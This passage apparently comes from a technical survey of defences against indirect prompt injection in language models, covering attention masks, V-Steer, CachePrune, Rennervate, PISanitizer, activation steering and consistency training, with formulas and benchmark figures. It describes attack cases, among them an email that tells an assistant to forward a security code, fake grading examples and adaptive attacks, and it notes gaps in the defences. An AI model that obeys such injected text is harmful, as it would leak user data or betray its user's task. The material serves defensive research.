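| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Heads that shift away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Heads that shift towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The heads that shift towards untrusted text seem to help the model notice an attack. With all factors on, the heads that shift away dominate, and the model flags injections less often than it does without the defence. It usually ignores the injected instruction without warning the user. Attack success was below 1% in all four conditions, so this test is more informative about detection than about security.

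### When a mask comes too late

Masking the injected tokens does not remove information that other tokens have already taken from them. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream left by the layer below. If an email ends with an injected sentence followed by a signature, the information can spread as follows:

1. In an early layer, the signature's tokens attend to the injected sentence, and the attention block adds part of its content to their residual streams.
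2. The next layer computes the signature's keys and values from those altered streams and stores them in the KV cache.
3. In a later layer, a mask stops the summary's tokens from reading the injected sentence.
4. The summary's tokens still read the signature, which now carries some of the instruction.

Rescaling the remaining attention weights to sum to 1 can make this worse. Suppose a head in the later layer puts 0.6 of its weight on the injected sentence, 0.1 on the signature and 0.3 on everything else. A hard mask on the injected sentence raises the signature's weight from 0.1 to 0.25, so more of the copied instruction passes through the head.

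Tokens can only attend to earlier ones, so a user request that comes before the email cannot take in information from the injected instruction. The rest of the tool result, the markers that follow it and anything the model has already written may do so. If the model has repeated the instruction in its reasoning, a mask on the email does not cover that copy.

ICON's formulas apply to attention from generated tokens to the input, in selected heads, so they do not change how input tokens attend to one another during prefill. HoS applies its factors in every layer and to input tokens too, so it can limit the spread of an injected instruction's influence from prefill onward. However, editing attention throughout a run can slow generation, which is one reason Zeng and colleagues edit cached values instead.

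### Why attention weights are an incomplete guide

A mask can lower a token's weight without removing its influence, because an attention head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. With the masked weights of 0.43 for the request and 0.13 for the injection, if the request's value is 1 and the injection's is 5 in the direction that decides the next action, the request contributes 0.43 and the injection 0.65.

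Extra attention to a defensive instruction doesn't guarantee a stronger effect either. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade students' answers, where a student can add an instruction to award full marks. They compared three defensive instructions on Qwen3-4B and measured attention per sentence, averaged over all layers and heads.

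| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention it receives | Attention to the injection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 0.0733 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Check for manipulation | After the answer | 0.0712 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| Use only the official rubric | After the answer | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

The rubric instruction received the most attention, but the instruction placed before the answer reduced attention to the injection far more. Li and colleagues attribute this to that instruction's position and wording, since it tells the model to treat the answer as data before the model reads it. The order of processing supports this explanation. The injection's tokens can attend only to earlier text, so only an instruction that precedes them can change the keys and values they leave in the cache. However, position and wording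 changed together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

This case study of prompt wording on one small model measured attention to the injection rather than the grade, so it is only indirect evidence about masks. The wider experiments did measure grades, and the results varied greatly by attack. With defensive instructions in place, handwritten commands still raised Qwen3-4B's grades in 23% of cases, while an attack made of 32 fake grading examples, each giving full marks, succeeded in 84%. Those examples contain no command to ignore the rubric, so a mask aimed at a few dominant tokens may have no obvious target.

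## What happens if cached values, neurons or whole tokens are masked instead?

An attention mask leaves a token's value unchanged, so an injected sentence with large values can still outweigh the user's request. A defender can instead shrink those values in the KV cache, switch off individual dimensions of the cached keys and values, or delete the injected tokens and run the model on the rest.

### How V-Steer chooses which heads to edit

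V-Steer, which Zeng and colleagues published in July 2026, scales cached values to settle conflicts between instructions of different priority. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to answer in English, but the user asks for French. V-Steer needs to know the positions of the privileged instruction, $\mathcal{A}$, and the lower-priority one, $\mathcal{B}$.

It then looks for attention heads where $\mathcal{B}$ has more influence than $\mathcal{A}$, using a technique called direct logit attribution. To choose its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit of token $y$ is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a fixed vector $\mathbf{r}_y$. Since the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have added, the logit is also a sum of separate contributions. Leaving normalisation aside, input token $t$ contributes the following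 through head $h$:

$$c_{h,t} = \mathbf{r}_y^\top W_{O,h}\,\alpha_{h,t}\,\mathbf{v}_{h,t}$$

Here $W_{O,h}$ is the learned matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. V-Steer takes $y$ to be the first token the undefended model would produce. It adds up the contributions of each instruction's tokens to get $\phi_{h,\mathcal{A}}$ and $\phi_{h,\mathcal{B}}$, and edits a head if

$$\phi_{h,\mathcal{B}} > \phi_{h,\mathcal{A}} + \epsilon$$

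where $\epsilon$ is a margin. In those heads it changes the cached values to

$$\mathbf{v}'_{h,t} = \begin{cases}(1+\gamma_+)\,\mathbf{v}_{h,t} & t \in \mathcal{A}\\ (1-\gamma_-)\,\mathbf{v}_{h,t} & t \in \mathcal{B}\end{cases}$$

The default settings, $\gamma_+ = 2.5$ and $\gamma_- = 0.75$, multiply the privileged instruction's values by 3.5 and cut the other instruction's values to a quarter. Suppose the model is about to start its answer with the French word "Je". The user's instruction adds 0.8 to that word's logit through one head, and the system prompt subtracts 0.1 through the same head. After the edit, these contributions become 0.2 and −0.35, so the head's total contribution falls from 0.7 to −0.15.

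This attribution ignores what later layers do with a head's output. That seems to matter little, because accuracy stayed within one percentage point when Zeng and colleagues instead chose heads with a gradient that includes the later layers. Editing every head raised accuracy slightly, but the share of outputs that collapsed into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%. Editing only the heads that the rule leaves out worked about as badly as no defence.

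The selection is less precise in models where several heads share one set of cached keys and values, as in the Llama 3 family. V-Steer edits the shared values if any head in the group meets the rule, which also affects the heads that don't.

### How value scaling differs from an attention mask

Take the head from the earlier example, which puts 0.2 of its weight on the user's request, 0.6 on the injected sentence and 0.2 on other text. The table shows how strongly each part's original values count after different edits:

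| Edit | User's request | Injected sentence | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attention to injection multiplied by 0.1, then rescaled | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Injection's values multiplied by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| V-Steer's default factors | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

Unlike an attention mask, value scaling doesn't strengthen the rest of the input, which may include a second injection that the defender missed. But the numbers in a row no longer have to sum to one. In the third row they sum to 0.46, so the head may add less to the residual stream than it normally would.

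V-Steer edits the cache after the model has processed the whole prompt, so, like a late attention mask, it misses anything that other tokens have already copied from the injected instruction.

### The cost of editing attention directly

Language models usually run on optimised attention code such as FlashAttention, which is fast because it avoids storing the full matrix of attention weights and moving all that data through the GPU's memory. A method that edits attention weights needs that matrix, so it has to use slower code and repeat the edit for every generated token. V-Steer changes the cached values once, and the optimised code then reads them as usual.

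Zeng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B took 10.3 milliseconds to generate a token without a defence, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 (2.4 times as long) with direct attention editing. Peak memory was almost the same in all three cases.

V-Steer still needs attention weights during prefill to compute the attributions, and the memory for these weights grows with the square of the prompt length. For a 10,000-token prompt in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, storing them all at two bytes each would take about 205 gigabytes. Processing one layer at a time, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, would reduce this to 6.4 gigabytes.

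### V-Steer's results on conflicting instructions

The main test is Control Illusion, a benchmark of simple conflicting instructions, such as to answer in two different languages or in upper and lower case. The table gives the share of answers that followed the system prompt. Each range covers four prompt formats.

| Model | No defence | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8–10.1% | 70.2–75.9% |
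| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6–10.8% | 79.2–85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.3–17.8% | 74.9–92.0% |

A system prompt telling the model that it must always follow the constraint reached at most 31.7%. Direct attention editing reached 58 to 79%, below V-Steer in every setting.

On IHEval, a broader benchmark that also covers safety and tool use, V-Steer raised the average score from 11.4% to 38.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 42.8% to 63.8% on Qwen2.5-32B. Adding a reminder of the priorities to the prompt raised the scores further, to 47.6% and 65.6%, slightly above those of a method that fine-tunes the model.

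The part of IHEval closest to indirect prompt injection puts the conflicting instruction in a tool's output. On that part, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero with and without V-Steer, and 11.0% with V-Steer and the reminder together. It also scored zero when the tool's text agreed with the higher-priority instruction, so the conflict can't be the only problem. Zeng and colleagues point to the model-specific formatting of tool outputs. V-Steer's good results come from conflicts between the system prompt and the user, so they give little evidence of how well it would protect an email assistant.

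Locating the instructions is another obstacle. In the Control Illusion tests, the researchers located the 5 to 20 tokens of each instruction for V-Steer by searching for text they already knew. A simpler version, V-Simple, treats the entire system prompt as $\mathcal{A}$ and the entire user message as $\mathcal{B}$. It usually did about as well as V-Steer on Control Illusion, but with Llama-3.1-8B it scored 10.0% on IHEval's task-execution category, compared with 40.3% for V-Steer. The equivalent for the email assistant would be to scale down every email in the tool result, including the parts the user wants summarised.

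### What V-Steer does to ordinary requests

V-Steer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 2.0 percentage points on IHEval cases where the instructions agree, although it should do nothing in those cases. Scores fell further in the two safety categories, by 8.6 points for resisting hijacking and 7.5 for withholding protected information.

General benchmarks contain no conflicting instructions to locate, so Zeng and colleagues used V-Simple for them. The score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.1% to 57.6%, and scores on tests of instruction following and reasoning fell by about two points each. Some loss is expected because V-Simple scales down the message that contains the question. Lowering $\gamma_-$ from 0.75 to 0.25 brought MMLU back up to 64.2%, but the model followed the system prompt in only 60.6% of conflicts, down from about 83%.

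Very strong settings can also produce misleading safety scores, because the output becomes so incoherent that the attack fails and the model doesn't follow the system prompt either.

### How CachePrune finds neurons to switch off

V-Steer scales a token's whole value vector in a head. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead switches off individual neurons, meaning single dimensions of the cached keys and values at a given layer. It learns one set of neurons from a few attacked prompts and switches them off in all retrieved text, so it doesn't have to find the injection.

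For every training prompt, Wang and colleagues obtain a poisoned response, which answers the injected instruction, and a clean one, which answers the user. The attribution loss is the difference between the probabilities of their first tokens, averaged over eight prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = p(y_1^{\text{poisoned}} \mid x) - p(y_1^{\text{clean}} \mid x)$$

Each activation $h_{i,t}$ of neuron $i$ at token $t$ gets the score

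$$a_{i,t} = h_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{i,t}}$$

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation estimates how far the loss would fall if the activation were zero. For example, an activation of 2 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.1. The neuron's overall score is its highest score on any token of the retrieved text, because a neuron may matter only at the few tokens where it is active.

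Using only the first token in the loss is enough because the start of a response largely determines which instruction the model answers. On Llama3-8B, attack success was 7.4% when the loss used only the first token and 14.8% when it used the whole response. Wang and colleagues did not see this effect when the model answered the injected instruction at the end of its response. This leaves a gap in the defence of an email assistant, which could write the summary first and then forward the security code.

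### How CachePrune protects the answer

Some high-scoring neurons also carry content that the model needs for the clean response. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate separate scores for each neuron's contribution to the poisoned and clean responses, and normalise them to get $p_i$ and $c_i$. They may prune a neuron only if

$$p_i > c_i \quad\text{and}\quad |p_i - c_i| > 2\min(|p_i|, |c_i|)$$

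A neuron whose scores are both positive qualifies only if $p_i$ is more than three times $c_i$. CachePrune takes the qualifying neurons with the highest overall scores, up to 0.5% of all neurons. It multiplies their activations by $1 - \alpha$ across the retrieved text, and the default $\alpha = 1$ sets them to zero. Later activations build on the pruned cache, so the edit can limit how far an instruction spreads during prefill.

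The protection matters more as CachePrune removes more neurons. It makes little difference when CachePrune removes 0.5% of them. At 5%, the protection raised Llama3-8B's F1 score (word overlap with a reference answer) on clean prompts from 6.5 to 27.5 and lowered attack success from 7.9% to 0.8%.

The strength $\alpha$ involves a similar trade-off. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced attack success from 13.5% to 6.4%, although the paper's discussion describes the opposite trend. At 1.5, the edit reverses the sign of the selected activations, and the F1 score on clean prompts was about two points lower than at the default.

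CachePrune selects more key neurons than value neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Keys determine how much attention a token gets, so CachePrune probably works partly by redirecting attention, as a mask does. Leaving most value dimensions unchanged would help preserve the text's content.

### CachePrune's own results

Wang and colleagues tested three models on two sets of questions about a given text, SQuAD and HotpotQA. Each cell gives the result without a defence and then with CachePrune:

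| Model | Questions | Attack success | F1 under attack | F1 without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | SQuAD | 27.9% → 7.4% | 19.6 → 22.8 | 28.2 → 28.7 |
| Llama3-8B | HotpotQA | 69.0% → 15.2% | 5.1 → 11.0 | 16.2 → 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | SQuAD | 9.0% → 0.7% | 19.0 → 23.1 | 22.8 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 25.6% → 5.5% | 10.1 → 13.3 | 14.1 → 14.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | SQuAD | 10.2% → 0.7% | 25.6 → 25.6 | 26.0 → 26.8 |
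| Phi-3.5-mini | HotpotQA | 21.7% → 1.8% | 7.7 → 9.8 | 14.1 → 14.2 |

All the F1 scores are low because the models write full sentences while the reference answers are short, so the useful comparison is how much the scores change. CachePrune does no visible harm to answers on clean text, but on attacked HotpotQA prompts it restores only about half of the F1 score that Llama3-8B lost.

Masking neurons learned from one kind of attack also helps against another, but less. Text injections succeeded 45.2% of the time without a defence, 9.2% when the masked neurons were learned from text injections, and 16.9% when they were learned from coding injections.

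Wang and colleagues also searched for ten extra tokens that would defeat each defence. The tokens raised attack success on Llama3-8B to 97.9% without a defence, but only from 7.4% to 7.7% with CachePrune. Each string had to work across 24 prompts, so an attacker who tuned the text to a single prompt might do better. On the other two models, the added tokens barely improved attacks even without a defence, so those results don't show how well the defences resist this kind of attack. None of the tests involved agents that call tools, a setting Russinovich included in his comparison of defences.

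Once the neurons have been chosen, the defence only multiplies part of the cache by a fixed mask. Wang and colleagues report that this adds no computation while the model generates its response. A service can also reuse the pruned cache when several users ask about the same document.

### Deleting the tokens that Rennervate flags

Two other defences use attention to find the injected text, then delete it from the input instead of redirecting activations. The model processes the cleaned text from scratch, so no copy of a deleted instruction remains in the cache. Cleaning the input also lets a defender use one model to remove the injected text and send the result to another, including one available only through an API.

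Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, present Rennervate. It works as follows:

1. The model starts to respond to the input, and Rennervate records how much attention up to 32 response tokens give to each token of the external text, in every head.
2. A small network combines these readings, giving more weight to the response tokens and heads that are most useful for detection. It then scores each input token as clean or injected.
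3. Rennervate averages the scores over five neighbouring tokens, which removes many isolated errors.
4. It deletes every token that still looks injected. If more than five flagged tokens appear in a row, it also reports an attack.

Rennervate's network has only 0.5 to 0.8 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 examples, mostly with simple injected questions, such as what the first month is called. On five models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, Rennervate reduced the attack success rate from between 60.8% and 85.9% to 0.2% or less.

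To measure the damage to the text, Zhong and colleagues had an automatic judge compare responses to cleaned text with responses to the original, uninjected text. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss, and Rennervate scored 43.6 to 46.8%. It scored only 1.9 to 16.6% on a grammar-correction task that wasn't in the training data, partly because these injections came with their own material, such as a sentence pair to compare, and some of it stayed in the text. The rate was still only 17 to 35% when the injections contained just an instruction, since one wrongly deleted word can spoil a grammar correction.

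Attackers who adapted to Rennervate had limited success. Two methods that use a language model to rewrite the injection repeatedly succeeded at least 94% of the time without a defence. Against Rennervate, they succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on four models, but 9% and 19% of the time on LLaMA3-8B. An attacker who used gradients to fool both LLaMA2-7B and the detector succeeded at most 5% of the time.

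### Provoking the injection with PISanitizer

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, deal with long inputs, where an injection may be one sentence among thousands of tokens. Their method deliberately makes a model obey the injection, in a separate run whose output nobody uses. It gives Llama-3.1-8B the retrieved text with an instruction to do anything the text tells it to do. If the text contains an injected instruction, the first output token should give it a lot of attention. The score of input token $k$ is

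$$s_k = \max_{\ell}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} a_k^{\ell j}$$

where $a_k^{\ell j}$ is the attention it gets from that output token in head $j$ of layer $\ell$, and $H$ is the number of heads. Taking the maximum over layers keeps a strong signal in one layer from disappearing in the average.

PISanitizer smooths the scores, finds the peaks and merges nearby ones. It deletes the highest-scoring group of tokens if the group's score exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to five times in case there are several injections.

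Geng and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, because wording that makes a model more likely to obey an injection also makes the injection easier to find. The special instruction matters because when they replaced it with the user's own question, the model also attended to the passages that contained the answer. PISanitizer deleted some of these passages, and the score on clean HotpotQA texts fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

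With the special instruction, the success rate of a strong combined attack on HotpotQA fell from 66% to 1%, and the score returned to 0.59, its value without an attack. On code completion, attack success fell from 73% to zero, but the score recovered only to 0.37, compared with 0.42 on clean code. Geng and colleagues suspect that this task suffers more when a few legitimate tokens are removed. On average, PISanitizer removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. It removed less than one token on average from clean texts.

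The same cleaning step protected GPT-5, whose internals the researchers couldn't access. On code completion, attack success fell from 68% to zero. They also tried six adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, such as repeating the injection or putting ten filler characters between its tokens, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds.

PISanitizer's model doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't distinguish an injected instruction from one the user wants the agent to follow. In a case of delegated authority, it could delete the steps the user asked for. The low loss on clean texts doesn't rule this out, because Geng and colleagues assume that retrieved text normally contains no instructions. Rennervate may have a similar weakness, since Zhong and colleagues show that it flagged a harmless role-playing prompt that included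 instructions for a task.

### What each method needs and what it can lose

| Method | What the defender must know | What it changes | What information it can lose | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attention editing | Which tokens to favour or suppress | Attention weights | Details in the suppressed text | 2.4 times as long per generated token |
| V-Steer | Where both conflicting instructions are | Cached values of both, in selected heads | Content of the lower-priority text | 1.01 times as long per generated token, plus attribution during prefill |
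| CachePrune | Where the retrieved text begins and ends, plus eight sample prompts | 0.5% of key and value dimensions throughout the retrieved text | Whatever else those dimensions encode, even in harmless text | One-off selection of neurons; no reported overhead during generation |
| Rennervate | Where the external text is, plus labelled injections for training | The input text | Wrongly flagged words and legitimate instructions | Up to 32 response tokens before cleaning, then a new run |
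| PISanitizer | Where the retrieved text is | The input text | Neighbouring words and legitimate instructions | About 1.8 seconds for a long text |

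## Does the model's representation return to the user's task?

If the email assistant writes the summary and ignores the injected instruction, the user gets what they asked for. The outcome doesn't show what happened inside the model. Its activations may have returned to roughly where they would have been without the injection, or the defence may have disturbed them so much that the model could no longer follow the attacker's sentence. Four claims need separate evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

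1. The attack fails. Almost every study of a steering or masking defence tests this.
2. The model completes the user's task while the injection is present. The tests of ARGUS, ICON, HoS, CachePrune and CounterSteer all measure this in some form.
3. Moving activations one way along a direction makes the model obey injections less often, and moving them the other way makes it obey them more often. Russinovich tested this for CounterSteer, and Lu and colleagues for ARGUS.
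4. The corrected activations match those the model computes for the same input without the injection. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train models towards such a match. Russinovich's diagram of injected tokens moving back among ordinary content is only a schematic, so it isn't evidence for this claim.

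### A failed attack and a finished task

An attack can fail without the model explicitly refusing it. In *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools, explicit refusals accounted for only a very small share of failed attacks.

A defence can also stop an attack by deleting information the agent needs for the user's task. PIGuard is a classifier that deletes tool messages it flags as injections. In Russinovich's comparison on gpt-oss-20b, it cut attack success from 46.6% to 1.1%, but the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed the user's task also fell, from 58.5% to 10.6%.

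CounterSteer does much better on that second measure, but only two of the five models completed more of the users' tasks with it than without it. These are the AgentDojo results with injections present:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CounterSteer | User's task completed, undefended | User's task completed, CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 62.1% | 73.4% |
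| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 85.0% | 79.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

On GLM-4.5-Air, CounterSteer stopped three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, without changing how often the agent finished the user's task. One reason is that an agent can complete both the attacker's task and the user's. Without a defence, Qwen3-30B's attack success and task completion rates add up to 115.6%, so it did both in at least 15.6% of cases. Blocking the attack in these cases can't raise the completion rate, because the agent already finished the user's task. A finished task therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the attacker.

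Russinovich's other tests are stricter because they compare the defended response with the same model's response when there was no injection. In 52 attempts to hijack gpt-oss-20b through a web page, the structured values in its tool calls matched exactly in 94.2% of cases. This check leaves out the text of the summary, which is most of the task here. When GPT-5.4 judged the whole response, it rated 57.7% as equivalent, compared with none without the defence. On Qwen3-30B, the structured values matched exactly in 57.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 rated 13.5% of responses as equivalent.

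The judge is strict. When Russinovich reran the undefended models on identical clean prompts, it rated only 40 to 64% of the new responses as equivalent to the old ones. The comparison suggests that gpt-oss-20b's actions recover more fully than its wording. But it compares only outputs, and a model can produce the same tool call from quite different internal states.

### Turning obedience up and down

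Russinovich ran the causal test described earlier on attacked episodes that he had kept out of the fit. The table gives attack success before and after he added or subtracted each model's direction:

| Model | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up by 11 to 22 points | 98.1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | up by 14 points | 98.1% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 55.8% | 21.2% → 3.8% |
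| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.5% → 82.7% | 80.8% → 1.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 3.1% |

Both Gemma figures come from the same causal test. For the other models, the right-hand column shows results for the deployed defence on 52 held-out web-page attacks per model, so the two columns start from different rates. In that column, the attacks on GLM-4.5-Air change a value in a legitimate call, while those on the other three models hijack a tool.

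The increases are more informative than the decreases, because garbling a sentence could stop a model from following it but is unlikely to make the model follow it more often. Russinovich also checked that the added direction wasn't making the models act indiscriminately. When he added it to GLM-4.5-Air with no injection present, the model took none of the attacker's actions and kept 88.5% of its utility.

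Obedience to injected instructions doesn't change smoothly with steering strength. On 52 parameter manipulations against gpt-oss-20b, subtracting half a standard deviation raised attack success from 80.8% to 92.3%, so very weak steering was worse than none. Weakening the deployed shift by a fifth raised attack success on web pages from 9.6% to 59.6%. These jumps look more like a threshold than a gradual return to normal.

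ARGUS passed a similar test in both directions, and the model also answered more of the users' questions as it followed fewer injections. Russinovich's causal test measures only obedience to the injection. It shows that the direction affects whether the model acts on the attacker's sentence, but it doesn't show what the model does instead.

### Could a random push do the same?

To test whether any large shift would stop attacks, Russinovich repeated the steering with shifts of the same size in random directions. On the episodes he had used for fitting, attack success ranged from 0 to 47.7% across these directions, so at least one of them stopped every attack.

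In a further test on 141 attacks, 2.6% succeeded with steering along the fitted direction and 19.1% with steering of the same size along a random direction. Of held-out attacks of the same kind, 98.1% succeeded against the undefended model. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from the size of the steering vector, and the rest from its direction.

The statistical support for that remaining difference is weak. The fitted direction's result lay 4.7 standard deviations below the average of six random draws, but Russinovich's exact permutation test gave $p = 0.125$. This kind of test asks how often a direction would rank first by chance. With $k$ random directions to beat, the smallest possible value is

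$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Beating seven random directions gives $1/8 = 0.125$, however wide the margin. Reaching the usual limit of 0.05 would take at least 19.

Two other results make chance a less likely explanation. One random direction did exactly as much damage to harmless inputs as the fitted direction, but 30 times as many attacks succeeded with it. Adding the fitted direction also raised attack success on all four models where an increase was possible, while none of the random directions Russinovich measured ever raised it.

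### A direction that predicts obedience without controlling it

One direction that Russinovich rejected shows why he insisted on the causal test. His "prohibition" direction separated held-out attacks cleanly and would have made a good detector, but steering along it barely changed the attack success rate, which was 29.9% with steering and 30.3% without.

He concludes that the direction encodes the outcome of the model's decision, not its cause. Suppose one layer determines that the model will forward the security code, and a later layer records that decision. A probe on the later layer can predict the behaviour almost perfectly, but erasing the record there may come too late to change the behaviour. The study of instruction overwrites described earlier overcame this problem by steering with its vector.

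### Does the model recognise the email as data again?

Ye and colleagues argue that injections succeed when a model mistakes tool output for user text. If they are right, a model that returns to the user's task would treat the email as tool output again. Russinovich tested their account on two models with a probe that distinguishes user text from tool text. He scored each passage by the probe's logit for "user" minus its logit for "tool", then compared the injected sentence's score with that of the genuine record next to it.

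On gpt-oss-20b, the injected sentence looked more like tool text than the neighbouring record did in 96% of samples, even though it posed as the user. But successful attacks scored as more user-like than blocked ones at all 12 layers, so the user-likeness score still helps to predict which injections work. On Qwen3-30B, the injected sentence looked less like tool text than its neighbour, and the score didn't predict success. Neither model represented the injected sentence as part of the system prompt.

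Steering produced the same split between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Moving activations along the role axis alone changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b, where that axis overlaps substantially with the direction fitted from followed and resisted injections. On Qwen3-30B, steering along the role axis had no effect at a matched strength, but steering along the fitted direction did. Russinovich has no usable result for the other three models. He didn't measure the link on Llama-3.1-8B or on the attacks that work against Gemma-4-31B, and his test on GLM-4.5-Air used attacks that rarely succeeded in the first place.

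The two earlier attempts to steer role representations, described in the section on steering vectors, also gave mixed results. Steering may therefore work on gpt-oss-20b partly by correcting the model's representation of who wrote the email. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer stops most attacks without relying on the role signal that this probe measures.

### Stronger obedience to which instruction?

A vector that makes a model follow instructions more closely would be of little use if it strengthened the effect of the attacker's instruction as much as the user's. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, encountered this problem with Llama-3.1-8B. In some of Zeng's tests, the system prompt conflicted with the user's instruction. Others put both instructions in the user's message and gave one social backing, for instance by attributing it to a CEO and the other to an intern. Previous work had found that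 models often ignore the system prompt but usually obey the socially backed instruction.

Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC above 0.89, which instruction the model would follow. The probe directions for clashes of role and clashes of social standing were almost perpendicular, so the model seems to represent the two separately.

Zeng then tried to give the system prompt some of the force of a social cue:

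1. Zeng averaged the layer-12 activations for prompts in which a majority view opposed a minority view.
2. From this, Zeng subtracted the average for prompts in which the system prompt opposed the user.
3. Zeng added the difference, at various strengths, to a new prompt of the second kind.

The new prompt asked for the capital of China. In one version, the system prompt set a limit of fewer than 5 words and the user asked for more than 30. The other version swapped the two requirements. Stronger steering shortened the answer in both versions, moving it towards the system prompt's requirement in the first and the user's in the second. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of which role gives the instruction.

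A simpler explanation is that the vector just makes answers shorter, and a single question with a word limit can't rule this out. The random control is also a problem because, in the first version, a random vector of the same length also shortened answers at high strengths. The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* reports that random directions increased compliance too.

Russinovich's CounterSteer avoids much of this risk by editing only the tool result, so even a direction that weakens every instruction equally would leave the user's request alone. CounterSteer could therefore succeed even if the model has no internal representation of "the user's task" to restore. Zeng edited the last token of the prompt, which can draw on both the user's instruction and the injected one. ARGUS edits the tokens of the reply, where position doesn't separate the two instructions, so its direction has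 to distinguish them by itself.

### What happens to the model's reasoning

*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* compares three kinds of steering on MCPTox and examines how each one changes the model's behaviour. All the experiments use one model, Qwen3-8B, in the mode where it writes out its reasoning:

- A difference-in-means vector often worked by making the attack less salient.
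- A second vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Steering with it often broke reasoning loops that were reinforcing themselves.
- A hypernetwork, which generates a new vector for each input, sometimes gave stronger protection. It was very sensitive to the outputs chosen as its target and to excessive steering.

Steering that makes an attack less salient comes closer to returning the model to normal than steering that breaks a loop, because a clean input contains no attack. Reduced salience also fits Russinovich's finding that gpt-oss-20b stopped quoting the injected instruction in its reasoning when steered. But an injected instruction can also have less effect because the model is processing the surrounding text poorly, in which case its activations would be no closer to those for clean emails.

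Breaking a loop may stop an attack without returning the model to the user's task. *MCPTox* found that switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised average attack success by 27.8%. If the reasoning leads the model to carry out the attack, anything that interrupts it could prevent the harm, but the agent might then do nothing useful. The tool-poisoning study itself recommends that researchers publish checks of the mechanism and of ordinary capability alongside defence rates.

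### Training activations to match the clean input

Two methods are relevant here because they directly train the model's internal state to match the user's task. Both use LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the model's existing weights, so they are not inference-time defences.

Shah and colleagues' method, activation consistency training, uses pairs of prompts. One contains the user's task and clean data, and the other is the same prompt with an injection. The method works as follows:

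1. The original model processes the clean prompt, and the researchers store its activations.
2. The model being trained processes the attacked prompt.
3. The researchers find the tokens that end both prompts. There are about six of them: the markers that close the user's message and open the reply, plus the first tokens of the reasoning section.
4. Training reduces the squared distance between the two sets of activations at those tokens, in every layer.

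For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\lVert \mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}(\text{attacked}) - \mathbf{h}_{0,t}^{(\ell)}(\text{clean}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of shared tokens and $\mathbf{h}_0$ comes from the original model. A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts so that the model doesn't drift on ordinary inputs.

Even a perfect match at these six tokens would not make the two runs identical, because the injected sentence's keys and values remain in the cache and every token of the reply can attend to them directly. Low loss on the training pairs also doesn't guarantee a close match on new attacks.

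Shah and colleagues compare activation training with output training, in which the model learns to give the same response to an attacked prompt as to the clean one. On gpt-oss-20b, output training did better against fixed attacks from one benchmark, with 4.4% attack success compared with 29.6% for activation training. Activation training did better against an attacker model trained on each defended target, with 37.0% attack success compared with 57.4% for output training. It also did better on four of the five models under this stronger attack, although neither method defended Gemma-4-E4B well. All the injection tests were single requests without tools.

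Shah and colleagues cite earlier work on the same two methods, which found that activation training brings the activations for clean and altered prompts closer together, while output training pushes them further apart. Both methods train for the same behaviour, so a model can learn to answer as if the distracting text weren't there while its activations move away from the clean ones. Success at the user's task therefore doesn't show that the activations have been restored.

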